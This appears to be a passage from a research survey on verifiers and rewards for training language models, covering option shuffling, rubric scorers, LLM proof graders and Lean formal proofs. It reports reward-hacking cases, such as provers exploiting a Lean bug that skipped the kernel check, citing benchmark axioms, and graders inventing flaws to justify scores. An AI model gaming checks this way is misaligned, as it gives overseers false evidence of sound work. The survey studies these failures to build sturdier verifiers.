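Shuffling the options changes the letter of the correct answer but not its content. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testers usually try only some of them. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) includes a selection that moves every option along one place at a time, so that each option occupies each position once. With four options, a model that always answers C is right exactly once, and a uniform guesser is right in all four orders 1 time in 256. But a model can still be right in every order by picking the longest option, if that option is correct, or by recognising the answer from memory.

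Requiring the right answer in every order of the options also penalises models for instability unrelated to favouring a letter. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options that the model had practically ruled out, while the plausible ones kept their places and letters, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers, respectively.

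*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options once lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on three medical tests by 27 to 45 points. Piercy and colleagues saw changes of at most 1.3 points on video questions with a newer model. Because the drops on the medical tests are so much larger, it would be worth checking that the answer key matched the shuffled options.

Shuffling the answer options during training reduces position bias but doesn't make answers fully stable. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a specialised decision model on questions with 12 options in 24 random orders. Shuffling in training reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from 4.5 to 1.4 points. The share of questions on which the answer changed with the order fell only from 13.0% to 10.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Redesigning the model to be insensitive to order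 reduced that share to zero and kept accuracy nearly the same.

### Changed questions as a training reward

Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier is a training reward based on perturbation, and it takes little compute because the program only has to check the same answer again. For ordinary questions, however, the model has to answer each version separately, which multiplies the compute needed to generate responses. The reward also becomes rarer. In the earlier four-option example, 10% of responses used sound reasoning, which led to the right answer 90% of the time. The next table assumes that a model's reasoning is either sound on all three versions or flawed on all three, and that flawed reasoning produces a uniformly random guess.

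| | One version | All three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward | 31.5% | 8.7% |
| Flawed share of rewards | 71% | 16% |
| Groups of eight with no reward | 5% | 48% |

The rewards are much more accurate, but the model learns nothing from nearly half the groups. A model that reuses a shortcut would keep far more of its rewards than one that guesses uniformly.

*CC-LEARN* (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-Coder model with a reward of this kind, based on its answers to a whole group of related questions, and compared this with ordinary rewards for single questions. Under a strict rule for consistency across variants, the group reward did as well or better on all five benchmarks, which covered science, common sense and multi-step questions. However, that rule resembles the training reward, and it measures answers, not the validity of the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest using their programs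 to produce training questions too, but they report no training results.

*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) slightly alters the question's image but keeps the correct answer the same. The method cuts the model's reasoning short, has the model finish it repeatedly, and adds a reward when the resulting answers agree. It assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the correct option, while flawed reasoning leads to varied answers. This penalises random guessing, but a model that always picks the longest option would still earn the reward because its answers agree.

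Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many test inputs to find bad answers it accepts. Submitting a list of labels to the ordinary train verifier would have revealed its flaw in seconds, but someone would have had to think of trying that.

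## Rewarding and grading the reasoning itself

Changing a question makes lucky answers rarer, but the verifier still checks only the answer. A stricter approach is to require a proof, or at least a complete written solution, and to reward a response only if its argument holds. Guessing then almost never works. If a model wrote a 20-step argument by picking each step at random from several plausible continuations, half of them valid, only about one attempt in a million would be valid throughout. That attempt would still deserve its reward, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

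Grading the reasoning makes the checker the weak point. When only the answer is checked, the guess rate β depends on how often flawed reasoning ends in the correct answer, but when a proof is checked, β is the share of flawed proofs that the checker accepts, however many answers are possible. If the checker accepts half of all flawed proofs, β is as high as it is for a yes/no question. Researchers have tried using small models that score solutions against a marking scheme, larger models that grade proofs written in ordinary language, and programs that check formal proofs.

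### A marking scheme for every problem

After sorting false positives into six kinds, Mang and colleagues built a reward model to penalise them. They did this in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. The criteria targeted the known kinds of false positive, for example by requiring solvers to check the conditions for each operation, but allowed any valid method. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own solution disagreed with the answer key.
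2. Gemini scored solutions from weaker and stronger models against these rubrics, from 0 to 10.
3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to predict the scores, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning.

The resulting scorer detected false positives better than two alternatives. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.69 out of 1. A Qwen3 model of the same size, given only a list of error types, reached 0.55, and an existing process reward model, which scores individual steps, reached 0.38. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that received the rubric scorer's top score were false positives.

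Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps, rewarding one for correct answers and the other according to the rubric scores. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini approved. By this standard, the answer-trained model solved 26.7% of the 30 problems and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. Miracle steps, in which the correct answer appears without support, fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips.

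Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so the model may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini approves. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, which makes this less likely. But over 1,024 attempts, even rare judging errors can affect the result. In the human labels described earlier, 304 solutions reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and Gemini had approved 9 of them, or about 3%. At that rate, a model that produced ten such solutions in 1,024 attempts would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one approved.

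The study also can't separate the value of the rubrics from the value of learning from a stronger model. That would require a run in which Gemini scored solutions without rubrics, which Mang and colleagues considered too expensive. They estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 Gemini calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

### How well models grade proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language-model judges with human experts. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. In the table, a proof counts as sound if the experts gave it at least 0.9 out of 1. The approximate figures are calculated from the other columns.

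| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but only because its wrongful rejections offset many of its wrongful approvals. Training depends on the individual verdicts. If one response in ten is sound, as in the earlier example, 80% of the proofs approved by a grader with these error rates would be flawed, which is worse than the 71% that came from guessing among four options. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because strong models wrote the proofs in this study, and a weaker model's errors may be easier to spot.

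The judges' errors varied with the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, several judges were harsher than the experts, who accepted routine steps without a derivation. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlation was weak (about 0.16), but a model could learn to exploit such a cue in training.

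GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts about as closely under a stricter rubric (a correlation of 0.67) as under the standard one (0.69). Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. However, the experts had graded only by the standard rubric, so a judge that applied the stricter one perfectly would also have agreed with them less.

Giving a marking scheme to a judge that had none helps much more. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 435 proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 7. When OpenAI's o3 saw only the problem and the proof, its scores differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average and were usually too generous. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average error fell to 0.96 points and o3 was no longer too generous overall. Taking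 the median of five such gradings, a method the researchers call ProofGrader, lowered the error to 0.93.

When ProofGrader's grades were far off, they were too high about as often as too low. It overrated proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even when a central claim was false, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap. In another test, o3 was less accurate when its marking scheme differed from the one the human graders had used, so part of the measured accuracy depends on using the same criteria as the human graders.

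Ma and colleagues also had ProofGrader pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect, and 4.62 for always picking the best proof. This suggests ProofGrader could be useful in training, but the 16 proofs were fixed in advance, whereas a model in training can adapt to its grader and learn to make errors that the grader misses.

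### Training against a proof grader

A grader's own task can be guessable. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. Because there were only three possible scores, the grader could give a flawed proof the right low score and invent a flaw to justify it. So they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on that check too.

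The quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, but its scores were no more accurate than before, so a test of the scores alone would not have shown the improvement. The gain may be overstated, because the meta-verifier that measured the quality of the reports also supplied the reward for it.

The grader then provided rewards for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and up to 24% of its reward depended on the assessment. On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

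In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used similar rewards on a much smaller scale. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it on problems with rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, graded its proofs. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. When it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem, it scored 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro.

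*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which officially entered the 2026 IMO. It combined three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of which the team had trained against a proof grader. The system wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round and accepted a proof only if it gave that proof full marks in all 16 judgments. Official graders awarded the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

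The system's own graders had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate panel of models afterwards. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, more votes from similar models would not help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

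Both IMO scores show that a system trained with proof rewards can write proofs that satisfy human graders, but both systems also used very large searches, so the scores don't show how much the rewards contributed. A grader may become less reliable as the proof writer improves. In another study in the survey, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader was retrained on new proofs that were hard to judge, while Mang and colleagues' scorer stayed fixed throughout training.

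### What Lean's kernel certifies

In Lean, getting from a problem to a score takes four steps:

1. A person or a model translates the problem into a formal statement.
2. A model writes a proof of that statement.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from Lean's rules, its axioms and earlier results.
4. An evaluation or training program turns the kernel's verdict into a score or a reward.

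The kernel's guarantee covers only the third step. It certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*).

A mistranslation can make a problem impossible, even when the formal statement looks exactly like the original. For integers, if a − b = 0, then a = b. In Lean, the same statement is false for natural numbers because their subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean also assigns default values to other normally undefined expressions, so 2/0 = 0.

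A mistranslation can also make a problem trivial. If a statement assumes that x is greater than 2 and less than 1, every conclusion follows, because no x satisfies both conditions. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had contradictory assumptions. A model could prove the conclusion from the contradiction and receive full credit without doing any combinatorics.

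*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for such vacuous statements. A program replaces the conclusion with an unrelated one and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this test after a formal statement about Fresnel integrals passed a review in which its translation back into English was judged faithful. The statement's assumptions each looked reasonable alone but contradicted each other.

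### The audit behind the survey's figures

Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, from Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman's automatic audit of five formal benchmarks. The total isn't a count of faulty problems. Most findings are warnings, such as a division without an explicit condition that the divisor isn't zero. One problem can trigger several warnings, and it can also appear more than once because the total covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks.

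Each of the 398 proven cases comes with a certificate that the statement is false, vacuous or otherwise unsound. More than half are in one benchmark, ProverBench, where nearly all seem to involve axioms. An axiom is accepted without proof, so if a benchmark file states a problem as an axiom, a model can "prove" the problem by citing that axiom.

These faults can raise or lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 faulty statements that had been impossible to prove. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one then solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The original version of ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, contained statements that were too weak, and provers scored lower on a repaired version. Outside the benchmarks, nobody noticed that a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended until an AI system called Aristotle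 found a trivial proof of it.

Other faults bypass the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug allowed one command to report success without an ordinary kernel check, and at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The Lean community has since fixed it and released a stricter checking program. Such bugs are especially dangerous in training because a model can learn to trigger them on many problems.

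Checking the meaning of formal statements remains difficult. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors in a 92-problem test set, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Human reviewers can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as faulty because its formal version does not require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. The exercise is to show that some subspace meets a map's null space only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Given the axiom of choice, such a subspace also exists in infinite-dimensional spaces, so the formal statement is true without that condition.

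*ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean proofs, identifies a related problem in research mathematics. In one case, a contributor's argument relied on five unproven assumptions, but the formal target they attached it to included none of them. The formal claim was therefore much stronger than the argument supported.

### Combining answer and proof rewards

Formal proofs can also support rewards for questions with very few possible answers. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a claim is true, false or unknown given a set of premises, a task where a blind guess is right a third of the time. Each response had to contain an argument for the claim and an argument against it, each with a Lean proof, and an argument that the premises don't settle the claim.

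One part of the reward depended on the final answer and the format. Another part scored each argument on its conclusion, proof and consistency with the rest of the response, and affected only the tokens in that argument. A response with the right answer but a failed proof could therefore earn credit for the answer and less for the argument. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six logic tests.

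| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, trained with answer rewards | 92.7% |
| Translated, trained with answer and proof rewards | 93.7% |
| Same training, with up to three proof repairs per question | 96.5% |

Translation into Lean accounts for most of the improvement. Adding rewards for individual arguments raised accuracy by only one point over answer rewards, and random rewards came within a point of answer rewards. The argument rewards clearly affected learning, because accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the rewards for arguments supporting the claim with those for arguments opposing it. But the tests scored only the answers, not the reasoning, so they may understate the benefit of checking proofs.

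Lean did not check the argument for an answer of "unknown", so a model could still guess that answer. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. A model could prove that a claim is undecided by describing two situations that satisfy all the premises, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, but Chen and colleagues did not require this. They also kept only questions that passed their Lean checks, so the scores provide little evidence about questions that are hard to translate into Lean.

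Gupta and Joshi describe another combination, in which a model's majority answer earns a reward only if a Lean proof confirms it. Average scores were about the same as with a real answer key (35.4 versus 35.6). The method translated each answer into Lean automatically before trying to prove it, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Automatic translation can therefore leave β well above zero even when the proof checker is exact.

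### Cost, coverage and remaining errors

The three kinds of checker differ in where the work and the errors lie.

| Checker | Main cost | Coverage | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scorer | A rubric for each problem from a stronger model | Problems the stronger model can solve | 17.6% of top-scoring solutions were false positives |
| Proof grader | Repeated judgments by large models | Any proof in ordinary language | Judges passed 38% to 75% of flawed university-level proofs |
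| Lean | A formal statement and a formal proof | Claims that Lean can express | Wrong or vacuous statements and loopholes around the kernel |

Grading can take a small share of the compute used in training. Moshkov and colleagues used 16 of 272 computing nodes for judges in each reinforcement learning run and the rest for writing proofs and updating the model. At the IMO, however, the first round alone required more than 6,000 judgments per problem, and the full run took about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems. With Lean, most of the effort goes into translating the problem and writing a proof detailed enough for the kernel to check, rather than into running the kernel.

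A known answer can make proof grading cheaper. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared a model's final answer with the key, then had GPT-OSS-120B check that the solution was complete, partly to filter out lucky answers. This procedure was 93.5% accurate on 200 solutions, with GPT-5.4 as the benchmark. People reviewed only the cases where the procedure and GPT-5.4 disagreed, so errors that both models made would go undetected.

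### Questions without a usable proof check

Many questions have no proof to check. The capital of Australia has to be looked up, a diagnosis depends on uncertain evidence about a patient, and the quality of a story depends partly on taste. A rubric can still list what a good response should contain, but a response can satisfy it without being good. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge credited responses with criteria they did not meet, and the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge avoided that trend, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78% of prompts.

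Software is a partial exception. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But someone has to write a complete specification first. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.
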